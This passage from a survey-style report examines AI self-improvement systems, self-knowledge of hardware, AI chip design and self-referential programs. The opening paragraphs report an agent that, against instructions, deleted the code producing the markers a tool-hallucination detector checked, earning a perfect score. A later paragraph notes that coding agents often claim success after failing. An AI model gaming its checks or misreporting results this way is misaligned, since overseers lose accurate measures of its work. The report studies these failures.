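To detect this, the researchers had the agent's code add special markers whenever it really used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, it was imitating a tool call. Agents earned up to one point for avoiding this and a second for actually using tools. The best honest solution in 150 iterations scored 1.67. It came from a line of agents that improved the logging of tool use and tried removing the invented calls from the text.

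Another agent reached the perfect score of 2.0 after only two modifications. Against its instructions, it had removed the code that added the markers the detector looked for, so the model could still invent tool calls without being detected. The researchers had hidden the detection functions from the agents, and they report that this kind of gaming was more common when the agents could see them. But hiding the functions was not enough, because the detector relied on markers produced by code that the agent could edit.

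### Choosing agents by their descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on the assumption that an agent which scores well on coding tasks will also be good at improving its own code. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, a 2025 successor, drops that assumption. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine scores an agent by the combined results of its *clade*, meaning the agent and all its descendants. It would tend to favour an agent that solves 30 per cent of its tasks but has children that solve 45 per cent over one that solves 40 per cent but has only weak children.

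An agent with few descendants provides little evidence about its clade's success rate. The system therefore keeps a probability distribution over each clade's success rate, draws a random value from each distribution, and expands the agent with the highest draw. A clade with few results has a wide distribution, so its agent sometimes gets the highest draw and is expanded. A theorem in the original paper states that, under certain assumptions, knowing this measure's true value would be enough to simulate Schmidhuber's Gödel machine. A real system can only estimate that value from the descendants it has produced so far.

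### Rewriting the procedure for improvement

The agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine could not edit the diagnosis step. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) removed this restriction. A hyperagent is a single program containing a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which rewrites both the task agent and itself. The meta agent can read the code and results of earlier versions and decide what to change. The model's weights, the tasks and the scoring stay fixed, as does the rule for choosing parents in the main experiments.

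On the full Polyglot benchmark, hyperagents improved from 8.4 to 26.7 per cent. The original system had reached 30.7, so being able to edit the whole procedure brought no advantage in coding. The benefit appeared elsewhere. These are median scores over five runs on two other tasks, predicting whether a conference accepted a paper and designing a reward that trains a simulated four-legged robot:

| System | Paper decisions | Robot rewards |
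|---|---|---|
| First agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Same, with the diagnosis adapted by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Hyperagents with a frozen meta agent | 0.0 | 0.213 |

The original system's diagnosis prompt was about coding, so the system failed on both tasks until the researchers rewrote the prompt. Hyperagents did at least as well as the hand-adapted version without that help, although their lead was not statistically significant.

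A model that guessed between "accept" and "reject" would be right about half the time, so the scores of zero for paper decisions mean that the agent wasn't giving its answers in the required format. Much of the rise from 0.0 to 0.710 therefore came from learning how to present an answer. The frozen meta agent scored zero because it usually failed to solve this formatting problem, so its score is weak evidence of how well the system could judge papers. The robot task is a better measure of what a revisable meta agent adds.

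Zhang and colleagues tested whether the meta agents had learned something general by freezing them and moving them to a new task, grading solutions to olympiad maths problems. The meta agents had 50 iterations to improve a task agent that initially scored zero. Those from earlier runs raised its score to 0.620, whereas the original meta agent left it at zero. Moving only the evolved task agents raised the score to 0.100. Here too, part of the gain must have come from fixing the format.

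Some of the evolved meta agents had built records of their own performance, which gave them a self-model based on measured results. One noted that its 55th version judged papers most accurately but rejected too many, and that the 64th was better balanced. After a later version accepted 94 per cent of papers, the agent recorded that the last change had overcorrected and wrote stricter criteria for the next version. Zhang and colleagues think such records explain much of the success on the new task, but they did not test this by removing the records.

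Other recent systems make smaller parts of the procedure editable. *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (2026) describes MetaSkill-Evolve, in which a fast loop improves the agent's skills and a slow loop improves the instructions that govern the fast one. According to *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026), Dream-RSI replays the history of discoveries to find better ways of exploring, and leaves the coding agent unchanged.

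### Training on material the model wrote

The systems above leave the weights alone, mostly because training a large model is expensive. An older method called STaR does change them. The model attempts problems with known answers, and the developers fine-tune it on the reasoning that led to correct answers. When it fails, they give it the answer as a hint and have it write reasoning that leads to that answer. The model produces all the reasoning, but it doesn't assess its own weaknesses, choose the problems, select which reasoning to train on or alter the method.

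*Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), by Zweiger and colleagues, describes a model that writes its own training examples from new material. The model can also write instructions for the update, such as how long to train. The researchers then train the model on those examples and test the result. An outer loop of reinforcement learning rewards the model for writing examples and instructions that led to better scores. A model learning multiplication this way might learn to write fully worked products instead of a list of rules because they improve its scores more.

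The outer loop can thus teach a model which kinds of lesson it learns from, without the model describing its own faults. The researchers still choose the material and supply the test. A change to the weights is harder to contain than a change to a prompt or a tool, because new and old knowledge share the same weights and a later update can damage what the model learned earlier. An archive of old versions would let the system return to one from before the damage, but only if its tests covered the lost knowledge.

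Some methods adjust a model's weights during use, when no correct answers are available. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes several that train the model to make its predictions more certain. These methods use the model's own confidence as the evaluator, which Chen and colleagues rank as the least reliable kind.

### Whether an agent has to direct its own learning

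Liu and van der Schaar argue that humans do too much of the thinking in such systems. By *metacognition* they mean a process that oversees learning, and they divide it into three parts: knowledge of one's abilities, the task and the available ways to learn; planning what to learn and how; and evaluating how the learning went and revising the plan. Metacognition is *intrinsic* when the agent does these things itself and *extrinsic* when it follows a procedure that people fixed in advance. Since people build every agent, the distinction depends on who makes the decisions during learning.

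They give two reasons why a fixed procedure will eventually fail. The agent may meet a new kind of task for which the procedure doesn't work, so people will have to redesign it. Or the agent may outgrow the procedure. For example, a system that learns from its own judgements will stall if it gets better at solving problems but not at checking the solutions.

Applying their distinction to the systems above gives the following picture:

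| System | Who assesses the agent | Who chooses what to improve | Can the agent change how it learns? | Who supplies the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STaR | An answer key | Designers | No | Designers |
| Voyager | The agent | The agent | No | Mostly the game |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | o1, shown the private tests | o1 | Partly, by becoming a better programmer | Designers |
| Hyperagents | The meta agent, from measured scores | The meta agent | Yes, except for the scoring and choice of parents | Designers |

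The hyperagent experiments support the first reason. The original Darwin Gödel Machine scored zero when it moved from coding to other tasks, and it recovered only after people adapted its diagnosis by hand. A system that could revise its own procedure didn't need this help. On the evidence so far, though, intrinsic metacognition matches the work of a human designer but hasn't clearly surpassed it.

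The evidence for the second reason is weaker. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, progress tapered off quickly when the first agent made every edit, as one would expect if the system had outgrown it. But the first agent may simply have been a poor programmer from the start. Game-playing programs are also a strong counterexample, since they reached superhuman strength at Go and chess by playing against themselves. *Hyperagents* points out that people designed these programs' learning algorithms, which then stayed fixed. Self-play had a reliable test, since the rules of the game determine the winner, and the task never changed. Agents may need to direct their own learning when the tasks vary, but the claim in the paper's title is too strong for a single task with a good evaluator.

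Liu and van der Schaar call the link between intrinsic metacognition and sustained progress a hypothesis that needs systematic study. Their case studies also differ in much more than who directs the learning. Voyager and STaR, for instance, use different models, tasks and kinds of memory.

### What diagnosis adds to the search

One could measure what diagnosis adds to blind trial and error by running the Darwin Gödel Machine several times with the same budget, tests and rule for choosing parents, changing only the diagnosis. In one version, o1 would read the parent's own failures. In another, it would read an unrelated agent's failures, and in a third, the parent would get a sensible suggestion picked at random. If all three did equally well, knowledge of the agent's particular faults would be adding nothing.

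None of the ablations described above makes this comparison. The Darwin Gödel Machine still uses o1's diagnosis both when the first agent makes every edit and when there is no archive. Freezing a hyperagent's meta agent stops it from getting better at diagnosis, but it can still read past results. MARS compares prompts that include advice with prompts that don't, but not with prompts that include general advice of the same length that isn't based on the agent's mistakes.

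Voyager did better when it chose tasks to suit what it could already do than when it followed an expert's curriculum. This is the closest thing to direct evidence that an accurate view of its own abilities helps an agent improve, but the comparison doesn't show how much of the advantage came from that view and how much from other features of the tasks it chose.

Even the three-way experiment would measure the value of knowing the agent's faults, wherever that knowledge came from. Testing self-knowledge in particular would require the agent, instead of o1, to diagnose those faults without the private tests. The studies of self-prediction suggest that the agent would have no special advantage in reading its own logs. Without the private tests, it would also have to work out which tasks it had failed, and current coding agents often report success when they have failed.

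## What models know about their hardware, and how AI redesigns hardware

The agents described so far changed their notes, code or weights, but not the chips they ran on. Suppose the multiplication model's errors arose because an operator had stored its weights in a coarser number format to save memory. The model could work around the errors with a calculator tool, but to find their cause it would need to know something about the system it runs on.

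### Three sources of hardware knowledge

A model might sense its hardware through introspection. For example, if a coarser number format changes the model's activations, those changes might cause it to report that something is different.

A model might also *recall* facts from its training text, such as which company's chips its developer uses. These facts indicate where similar systems usually run. The model would give the same answer if an operator moved it to different chips, so the answer is correct only if the model happens to be running on the usual ones.

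A model might also *read instruments*. An agent that can run commands can check the machine's processors, their temperature, the memory in use and any logged hardware errors. It can also look up the format of its own weights, if it has permission to open the file that describes them. This is the most dependable of the three sources, and it requires no special access to the network's inner workings, since an engineer who ran the same commands would learn the same things. But instruments report only what they were built to measure, and some hardware faults are never logged.

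### Faults that give no warning

When a chip detects a fault in itself, it normally records an error or stops. In *silent data corruption*, a faulty chip returns a wrong number without warning, and the program carries on with it. In 2021, engineers at Facebook described a processor core that calculated the whole-number part of 1.1 to the power of 53 as 0 instead of 156. A program that used this kind of calculation to work out file sizes treated some files as empty, and their contents went missing.

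In a neural network, one wrong number may have no noticeable effect, or it may spoil everything calculated from it. During training, the error can also end up in the weights and stay there after the faulty chip is removed. In its 2023 report on the first Gemini models, Google said it expected silent corruption to affect training every week or two.

Data centre operators find these faults by running test programs with known answers on idle machines and by watching training runs for sudden jumps in the error. Google also replayed stretches of training. A replay should give exactly the same numbers, so any difference points to a faulty machine.

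Each of these tests compares a chip's result with one obtained independently. A model checking its own arithmetic would usually do so on the same chip that made the mistake. It could instead have another machine repeat the calculation. Both the problem and the remedy resemble those for a model reviewing its own answer.

### Whether a model can tell that its weights are less precise

No published experiment has planted silent corruption and asked a large model whether it noticed. *Anosognosia in LLMs* (Izawa, Minegishi and Yamakata, 2026) tested *quantization*, a change that is easier to control. The title refers to a condition in which people with brain damage don't recognise that they are impaired. Developers usually store each weight in 16 bits, and quantization rounds the weights to 8 or 4 bits so the model takes up less memory. A 4-bit number has only 16 possible values, so a group of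 neighbouring weights shares a scale factor that stretches those values to fit the group's range.

Unlike sampling temperature, quantization alters the network's calculation itself, so in this case there is something to sense.

The researchers took four open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters and made 8-bit and 4-bit versions of each. They used simple rounding and two methods, GPTQ and AWQ, that use sample text to reduce the error quantization introduces. They asked the 16-bit originals and the quantized versions whether anyone had modified them, whether their weights were quantized, and whether those weights were 16-bit, 8-bit or 4-bit. Each question came in 240 wordings, with the options in different orders. The originals were the control, because a model that always claims to be quantized would appear to detect quantization if researchers tested only quantized versions.

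The 8-bit models answered much as the 16-bit ones did. At 4 bits, Qwen3-8B said more often that it was quantized, but Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-32B hardly changed their answers. The results also varied greatly between quantization methods. Izawa and colleagues attribute the shifts to damaged performance, not awareness. Showing each model one of its own earlier answers before asking made no consistent difference.

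The 8-bit test was difficult because quantization left three of the four models with almost no impairment to notice, changing their average scores on two benchmarks by no more than 0.2 points. The 4-bit results are more informative. Simple rounding to 4 bits lowered Qwen3-32B's MMLU-Pro score from 69.1 to 25.8, yet the model's reports about itself, averaged over the three methods, stayed largely the same.

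The information was present inside the networks. The researchers gave the same prompts to the 16-bit, 8-bit and GPTQ 4-bit versions and recorded their activations. They then trained a linear classifier, a simple statistical model, to tell the versions apart. At the input layer, which they had not quantized, its accuracy was 33.3 per cent, the same as chance. After the first quantized layer its accuracy was almost 100 per cent, and it stayed above 80 per cent through the rest of the network. A similar classifier given only the models' written answers scored just under 40 per cent.

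The models could be trained to report this information. Izawa and colleagues trained a single adapter, a small set of extra weights, on all three versions at once. Every version received identical text, so the adapter could get the right answer only from differences inside the network. After about 600 training steps, it gave the correct number of bits more than 90 per cent of the time, and eventually 100 per cent, including on wordings that were not in its training data.

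The adapter had not learned what quantization is. On models quantized by AWQ or by simple rounding, it described every 8-bit model as 16-bit. Its accuracy also fell sharply when only the number of weights sharing a scale factor changed. Training on two quantization methods instead of one didn't help with a third. Although the adapter had taught unmodified 16-bit models to state their number of bits correctly, it also made them more likely to claim that they were quantized or abnormal.

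That makes it doubtful that similar training could teach a model to sense a faulty chip. A quantized model carries the same distortion in every calculation, yet the adapter failed after a small change in the method. Chip faults vary and may appear only for certain inputs. Izawa and colleagues suggest having a model memorise what its undamaged state looks like and report any departure from it, which would not require an example of every fault, but they haven't tested this. They also switched off written reasoning throughout and used no model above 32 billion parameters, so larger models might do better.

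### Reporting on a calculation in progress

Proprioception is the sense that tells people where their limbs are without looking. In *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, Geiping (2026) trained models to report three kinds of state: which parts of the network handled a given word, what probabilities the network gave to the next word, and what a middle layer would have predicted if the calculation had stopped there. All three are properties of the network's calculation, not measurements of the chip.

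The main example concerns *mixture-of-experts* models, whose layers contain many small sub-networks called experts. A router sends each token to a few of them. The text never shows which experts the router chose, but anyone with access to the network can look this up and check whether a model's report about it is right.

Blandfort and Pawar found that training a model to describe itself also changes the model, so the description goes out of date. Geiping avoided this by reading the correct answer from the same run of the network he used for training, so if the routing changed during training, the correct answers changed too.

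The table shows percentages of correct answers for LFM2.5-8B-A1B, which has 32 experts in each of these layers. The lookup table always gives the most common answer for a given word and layer.

| Question about an earlier word | Random guess | Lookup table | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which expert did the router rank highest? | 3.1 | 19.0 | 70.5 |
| What was the likeliest next token that did not in fact follow? | under 0.01 | 14.1 | 67.9 |
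| How uncertain was the prediction of the next token? | 5.6 | 21.8 | 53.8 |
| What share of the routing weight went to the top expert? | 1.0 | 5.6 | 8.4 |
| From which layer on did the final prediction stay the same? | 4.2 | 40.2 | 42.1 |

The model learned to answer some of these questions and made almost no progress on others. It may have identified the top expert by reading its own state, or by learning which expert usually handles a word in a given context. The lookup table is a weak baseline because it ignores context. A second model trained on the same conversations and routing records would be a stronger baseline.

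Geiping's test of near-ties bears most directly on hardware. A computer rounds numbers slightly differently when it processes many conversations together than when it processes one at a time. When two experts' scores are almost equal, that difference can decide which one the router picks. The trained model named one of the two leading experts, but it could only guess which one the router had picked. It therefore couldn't detect the only effect in the study that came from how the computer did the arithmetic.

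When Geiping overrode the model's routing, its reports were still right more often than chance, except when he replaced the top expert with a random one. This suggests that the model wasn't relying on the text alone. He also points out that developers could give agents tools to query the state of their own networks, but rarely do. A tool that returned the router's actual choice would be right every time, including in near-ties between experts.

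### Placing the components of a chip

AI has helped design hardware without any of this self-sensing. One of the best-known examples is AlphaChip, a Google system that arranges components on a chip. Google uses it to help design its tensor processing units (TPUs), the chips on which the company trains and runs its AI models.

By the time AlphaChip starts work, engineers have already decided what the chip will calculate and which components it needs. The largest components, such as blocks of memory, are called macros. Their positions determine how long the wires must be, and so affect the chip's speed, size and power use. AlphaChip divides the area into a grid and places the macros one by one. A conventional program then arranges the smaller components around them, and the system scores the result:

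cost = wire length + *λ* × density + *γ* × congestion

Density measures how tightly the components are packed, congestion measures how crowded the wiring will be, and *λ* and *γ* set the weight of each. AlphaChip uses reinforcement learning, with the negative of this cost as its reward. The cost is only a proxy for what engineers care about, such as how fast the chip will run and how much power it will use. To find those out, they have to route all the wires with slower software.

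AlphaChip also gets better at placing components as it gains experience. *That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024) reports that a version trained on other chip designs achieved in six hours a result that an untrained version only approached after 48 hours. The system learns about chip layouts and needs no information about the machine it is running on.

### The dispute over AlphaChip's results

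Google researchers reported in *Nature* in 2021 that the method took less than six hours to produce layouts as good as or better than those of human experts. Other chip designers doubted this. Many favour *simulated annealing*, a much older method that makes random changes to a layout. It keeps the improvements and some of the harmful changes, but fewer of the harmful ones as it goes on. A 2022 study inside Google claimed that a well-built version of this method beat AlphaChip. Google declined to publish the study, and an internal committee concluded that the study's experiments did not support its claims.

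Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, who were outside researchers, then tested the method and published their results in 2023. Goldie and colleagues, who had developed AlphaChip, replied that the critics had not run it properly. They said that testing it without first training it on earlier designs was like judging a Go program that had never seen a game. In the current, revised version of their study, *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023), the critics respond to most of the objections with new experiments.

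| | Google's *Nature* paper | Critics' first tests | Critics' revised tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice on earlier designs | 20 chip blocks | None | Google's released pre-trained model, and the critics' own pre-training |
| Parallel processes gathering experience | 512 | 26 | 256 |
| Graphics processors for training | 16 | 8 | 8 |
| Training iterations | Not given | 200 | 400 |
| Manufacturing technology | 7 nanometres or smaller | 45 and 12 nanometres | 7 nanometres added |

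Cheng and colleagues report that simulated annealing and human experts still did better than the latest AlphaChip, with far less computing power. Citing Google's own papers, they argue that using fewer processes makes training slower but no worse. They also note that Google has never released all of the code and data. For instance, outsiders can run the program that scores chip layouts but can't read its code.

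Goldie and colleagues rely on evidence from inside Google. The company used 10 AlphaChip layouts in its TPU v5e, 15 in the v5p and 25 in the v5p's successor, Trillium. In a blind 2020 comparison, AlphaChip beat one leading commercial program on 13 blocks, lost on four and tied on three. Against another, it won on 15, lost on one and tied on four. The vendors' licences prohibit publishing such comparisons in detail, so no outsider can check them. *Nature* investigated the complaints and in 2024 published an addendum to the paper, without retracting or correcting it.

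Both sides could be partly right. AlphaChip may work well on TPU blocks, which resemble the blocks it was trained on, and lose to older methods on the designs that outsiders can test. Google's continued use of the layouts is good evidence that they work in real chips, but it doesn't show that simulated annealing would have done worse. People on both sides also have interests at stake. Igor Markov, a prominent critic and co-author of the unpublished Google study, works for Synopsys, which sells competing software. Two of AlphaChip's developers have since founded a company based on their work.

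Which method performs better matters little for self-improvement, because both search for a layout that scores well on a measure that people designed, and simulated annealing involves no learning.

### AlphaEvolve's circuits and kernels

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, can work on any problem whose solution is a program that a computer can score. A person supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change and writes an evaluator that runs a candidate program and returns its score. AlphaEvolve picks some earlier programs from its database and shows them, with their scores, to Google's Gemini models, which propose an edit. AlphaEvolve makes the edit, scores the new program with the evaluator and stores the result so later edits can build on it. Its database works much like the Darwin Gödel Machine's archive, but AlphaEvolve edits the program it has been given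 rather than its own code.

Engineers describe circuits in a kind of programming language, so AlphaEvolve can edit circuit designs too. In 2025 Google said that AlphaEvolve had removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit used in matrix multiplication, and that a coming TPU would include the change. Such proposals must pass checks that the new circuit still calculates the same results. Google acknowledged in its technical paper that ordinary design software, used at a later stage, had independently found the same simplification.

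Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), a progress report, makes the larger claim that the company now regularly uses AlphaEvolve to optimise its next generation of TPUs. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, describes one circuit as "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that the company built it into the chips. The system also took two days to find better rules for deciding what a memory cache should discard, work that had previously taken people months. The report doesn't describe the circuit or quantify how much it improved the chip. These are the company's claims about its own product, and nobody outside can yet test them.

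AlphaEvolve also improves *kernels*, the short programs that tell a chip how to perform an operation such as matrix multiplication. In 2025 Google reported that AlphaEvolve had made one kernel used by Gemini 23 per cent faster. The evaluator ran each candidate on real TPUs and timed it. The timings gave AlphaEvolve accurate information about the hardware, so Gemini did not have to sense the hardware while proposing the code.

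A model that could sense its hardware perfectly would still need much more to improve it. If the multiplication model detected that rounding in its chips was causing its errors, it would need software to design and check circuits, a factory to make the new chip, and permission and money to use both. Storing its weights in 16 bits again might be a better solution. The operator would only have to change the settings, and the model could recommend this after reading a configuration file.

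### Ricursive Intelligence

Anna Goldie and Azalia Mirhoseini, who led the work on AlphaChip, want to connect chip design and model training in a loop. When their company, Ricursive Intelligence (2025), announced its launch in December 2025, it said that AI models would design better chips and that those chips would train more advanced models. The company had raised $35 million by then. Within two months it raised another $300 million at a $4 billion valuation, from investors including Nvidia.

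At that point Ricursive had fewer than ten employees, according to The Star's *Silicon Valley wants to build AI that can improve AI*, a reprint of a New York Times report. Goldie told the newspaper that the "first phase of the company is just to accelerate chip design" for other firms. The company might later build its own chips and train its own models on them. CIOL's *Ricursive's $4B Valuation Tests Investor Faith in AI-Designed Chips* noted that the company had no chip on the market and no public benchmark results, so investors were relying mostly on the founders' earlier work.

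In October 2026, the founders said that Ricursive optimises a whole chip at once, whereas the usual method divides it into dozens of blocks, according to Infobae's *Startup de exGoogle recaudó 300 millones de dólares* (2026). They said this produces unusual layouts, some of them wavy, and promised to explain more later. Goldie also talked about what would be possible if a chip took a week to design. Investors have backed the loop, but the company hasn't publicly shown a chip designed by its system, or a model that improved because of one.

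### How long a new chip takes

Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Ricursive Intelligence* puts the time to design a chip at 12 to 24 months for older manufacturing technology and 18 to 36 months for the most advanced. Sequoia invested in Ricursive, so it has a reason to stress how slow the current process is. The figures cover only design. A factory must then make the chips, which takes months, and engineers have to test them, build them into servers and adapt the software.

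Published dates for Google's TPUs allow an estimate of how long this later stage takes. Goldie and colleagues list when Google sent the AlphaChip layouts for each generation to be manufactured, and Google announced when customers could use the chips.

| Chip | Design sent to the factory | Offered to cloud customers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPU v5e | August 2020 | August 2023 | 3 years |
| TPU v5p | September 2021 | December 2023 | 2 years 3 months |
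| Trillium | October 2022 | Late 2024 | About 2 years |

Google may have used the chips internally before it offered them to customers, so the real gaps could be shorter. Even so, they limit what faster design can achieve. If design takes *D* months and everything afterwards takes *F* months, then reducing *D* to almost nothing makes the whole process faster by a factor of at most

(*D* + *F*) / *F*

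According to Peddie's *AI firm uses AI to speed up chip design*, Ricursive aims to cut chip design from years to weeks. If design and the steps that follow it each take two years, this would at most halve the total time, because a new chip would still need about two years after design to reach customers. Companies can release chips more often by overlapping projects, but they would have to begin each design before engineers had learned how the previous one performed in use.

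An agent like the Darwin Gödel Machine can test a change to its scaffold and adopt it the same day. A change to the chips affects far more computation but takes years, and by then the developers will probably have replaced the model that proposed it.

### Whether the successor is the same system

Dean calls AlphaEvolve's circuit an example of "TPU brains helping design next-generation TPU bodies". Several separate systems are involved, rather than the single one this phrase suggests. The network that places components in AlphaChip is separate from the language model that will run on the finished chip. With AlphaEvolve, one version of Gemini proposes the circuit, and a later version will probably use it.

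Whether this counts as *self*-improvement depends on what stays the same. If an operator copies a model to new chips and changes nothing else, most people would call it the same model because it has the same knowledge and habits. It may run faster, and small differences in rounding may occasionally change a word. If the model caused the move and now runs faster, it has improved its own speed and could use that to attempt more solutions to each problem.

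If the developer uses the new chips to train a new model, the weights change as well, and the scaffold probably will too. The old model is then an ancestor of the new one, since it helped make it and the two share a developer and perhaps some training data. Yampolskiy's idea of a system that creates a better one with the same goals fits this case only if the goals carry over, which a new chip does not ensure.

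One could also treat the whole company, including its engineers, models, factories and chips, as the system that improves. In that case the system does improve itself, so the term "self-improvement" is fair. But people make most of its decisions, so Yampolskiy would class the improvement as indirect.

The distinction matters in practice because a successor can't simply inherit its predecessor's knowledge of itself. Izawa and colleagues' adapter failed when they changed only how the weights were grouped. A model that had learned to recognise its normal state on one generation of chips might have to relearn it on the next, whereas a command that lists the machine's processors would give the right answer on both.

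## Whether a program needs a complete model of itself to improve

An agent can learn a few facts about itself by running a command that lists its machine's processors. A program can also hold a complete description of itself, at least as text, and mathematicians have known how since the 1930s. Such a text avoids the infinite regress of self-models that Yampolskiy warns a self-improving system faces, in which a complete description must include a description of itself, which must include another.

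### A program that prints itself

A *quine* is a program that prints its own source code without reading the file it is stored in. In Python, one fits on a single line:

```
s = 's = %r; print(s %% s)'; print(s % s)
```

The first instruction sets *s* to a text template for the whole program, with a gap marked `%r`. The second instruction fills the gap with a quoted copy of the template, turns the double percent sign into a single one, and prints the result, which is the original line.

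A program can't contain a literal copy of itself, because a part is always shorter than the whole. A quine gets around this by storing a description of its code with a gap where the description itself would go. When it runs, it uses the description twice, as the template and as the text that fills the gap.

A program can do more with its source than print it, as Stephen Kleene proved in 1938. Let *f* be any procedure that takes the source of one program, always finishes, and returns the source of another. Write *a* ≃ *b* when programs *a* and *b* compute the same function. Kleene's second recursion theorem states that for every such *f* there is a program *e* with

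*e* ≃ *f*(*e*)

So there is always a program *e* that behaves exactly like the program *f* produces from it. If *f* turns any source *x* into the program "print *x*", then *e* prints its own source, which makes it a quine. If *f* turns *x* into a program that counts the multiplication signs in *x*, then *e* counts the multiplication signs in its own source.

The proof uses the quine's trick of applying a text to itself. For any program *u*, let *d*(*u*) be the program that runs *u* on *u*'s own source, treats the output as a new program, and runs that. Let *v* be the program that takes *u* and returns *f*(*d*(*u*)), and let *e* be *d*(*v*). When *e* runs, it first runs *v* on *v*, which returns *f*(*d*(*v*)). Because *e* is *d*(*v*), this output is *f*(*e*), which *e* then runs.

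### Von Neumann's self-reproducing machine

In the late 1940s John von Neumann arrived at the same structure by asking how a machine could reproduce. Machines usually make things simpler than themselves, whereas living things reproduce and evolve into more complex forms. He imagined a container full of floating parts and a machine that could pick them up and join them together. The machine has a constructor, which builds whatever a tape describes, a copier, which duplicates tapes, and a controller. It also carries a tape that describes all three components. It reproduces in three steps:

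1. The controller has the copier duplicate the tape without interpreting it.
2. The controller has the constructor follow the tape and build a new constructor, copier and controller from loose parts.
3. The controller attaches the spare tape to the new machine and releases it.

The new machine can then do the same. Designers could add a fourth component that does some other job and include its description on the tape, and every descendant would inherit it. A random change to that part of the tape would give the descendants a new ability or take one away, so these machines could evolve. Damage to the description of the other three components would usually leave the descendants sterile.

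*Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) quotes von Neumann's view that there is "a minimum number of parts below which complication is degenerative". Machines below this threshold can build only simpler machines, while those above it can build machines at least as complex as themselves. Von Neumann never defined "complication" exactly. He described it as "the potentiality to do things" and was sure that the threshold was connected with self-reproduction.

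### A program that simulates and rewrites itself

Zhang and colleagues (not the group behind the Darwin Gödel Machine) propose a similar threshold for AI. They suggest that a self-improving system needs the ability to simulate itself. They call this "introspection", after a textbook's name for a program that simulates its own source code. The experiments with planted concepts instead tested for true reports about internal states.

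Their design combines three procedures that always finish. A simulator, written here as sim, runs a program's source for at most *T* steps and records each state of the simulated machine. An evaluator *V* judges the record, and a modifier *M* uses the verdict to write new source code. Kleene's theorem then guarantees that there is a program *ω* with

*ω* ≃ *M*(*V*(sim(*ω*)))

When *ω* runs, it regenerates its source, simulates it, evaluates the record of that simulation and outputs a revised program, which then does the same. If *ω* contained a multiplication routine that dropped carries, the record would include the step where the routine lost a carry. The evaluator could mark the product as wrong, and the modifier could try another routine.

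The simulation needs the limit of *T* steps because some programs never stop. Without a limit, simulating one of them would never stop either, and Kleene's theorem wouldn't apply. But the limit also prevents *ω* from simulating a whole run of itself. Simulating *T* steps takes at least *T* steps, and *ω* still has to evaluate and modify afterwards. So in the straightforward version of the design, the simulation always ends before the simulated copy reaches its own evaluation.

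Zhang and colleagues describe a way to replace even the kernel, the part that Maes argued a system must be unable to change. The program stores the new kernel as data, hands control to it, and then overwrites the old one, so it never overwrites the instructions it is executing. A badly written new kernel could still halt the program.

They also prove that such a program can turn itself into any other program in a finite number of steps. In the proof, the program accepts every change and counts through all possible strings until it reaches the one it needs. This method can produce every improvement, but it can also produce every bad program, and it doesn't help the system tell them apart.

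### The proposed threshold and current models

They conjecture that a system can sustain recursive self-modification only if it starts with this architecture. To compare it with real systems, they list four properties and judge to what extent current language models have each one.

| Property | What the system does | Verdict on current models |
|---|---|---|
| Self-modelling | Builds a model of its own computation | Partial |
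| Self-simulation | Runs the model on hypothetical inputs to predict its own behaviour | Weak |
| Self-evaluation | Compares the predictions with what it really does | Unreliable |
| Self-modification | Changes itself to reduce the differences | Shallow, with gains that soon level off |

They call the overall result *quasi-introspection*, meaning fragmentary and approximate self-knowledge. This conclusion is based largely on the experiments already described, and it fits them. But the fourth property is a questionable measure of improvement, because a system could reduce the differences just by becoming more predictable. The formal design doesn't have this problem, because its evaluator can score anything, including performance on a task.

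Zhang and colleagues suggest several reasons for the gap. Deployed models have no established access to their own weights, a single pass through the network allows only limited computation, and a model's reports about itself may just repeat its training text. Their argument that a model could describe its weights only approximately, because weights are numbers and not symbols, is unconvincing. A computer stores each weight as a fixed number of bits, so an agent with permission to open the file could copy it exactly. The file is far too large to fit in the model's context, which is a more serious difficulty.

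### What the proof of necessity covers

Zhang and colleagues prove part of their conjecture, but only for a finite program that meets three conditions. It gets none of its source code from outside, it computes every change itself, and it can write anything to any part of itself while leaving the rest unchanged. If such a program makes an empty edit, which changes nothing, it has to output its entire source exactly. It can't contain a literal copy of its source and gets none from outside, so it must regenerate the source from a stored description, as a quine does.

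This argument assumes that the program writes out its whole successor at every step. A program that overwrites one line in place doesn't have to reproduce the others. The argument also shows only that the program needs a description of itself and some means of decoding it, not that it needs a simulator or an evaluator. The proof doesn't use the idea of improvement.

Many systems improve without a complete self-model. Gradient descent, the usual way of training a neural network, calculates how a small change to each weight would affect the error, then adjusts the weights to reduce it. This requires access to every weight, but the network doesn't need a description of itself. Engineers often repair a large program after reading only the faulty part. Evolution is closer to von Neumann's machine because a cell copies its genome, but no organism simulates itself to choose its mutations. The Darwin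 Gödel Machine more than doubled its benchmark score without a model of the weights it ran on.

Zhang and colleagues' best reply is that these systems don't improve *themselves* autonomously. If engineers or a training algorithm make the changes or provide the access needed to make them, the system depends on outside help. If mutation makes the changes, the system hasn't worked them out. Zhang and colleagues do allow outside rewards, because a reward can help a system choose among changes but can't give it the access it needs to make them.

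This protects the theorem but weakens the conjecture considerably. The theorem now concerns only one kind of independence, and it gives no reason to think that systems without it must stagnate or degenerate, as a threshold like von Neumann's would imply. Zhang and colleagues place blind mutation below his threshold, but by their own account of his machines, random changes to the tape can become useful because the machines reproduce themselves. Whether a system has the independence they require also depends on where one draws its boundary. An agent that reads its source from a disk gets it "from outside" only if the disk is not counted as part of the agent, and that choice does not change what the agent can do.

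### Having the source code and understanding it

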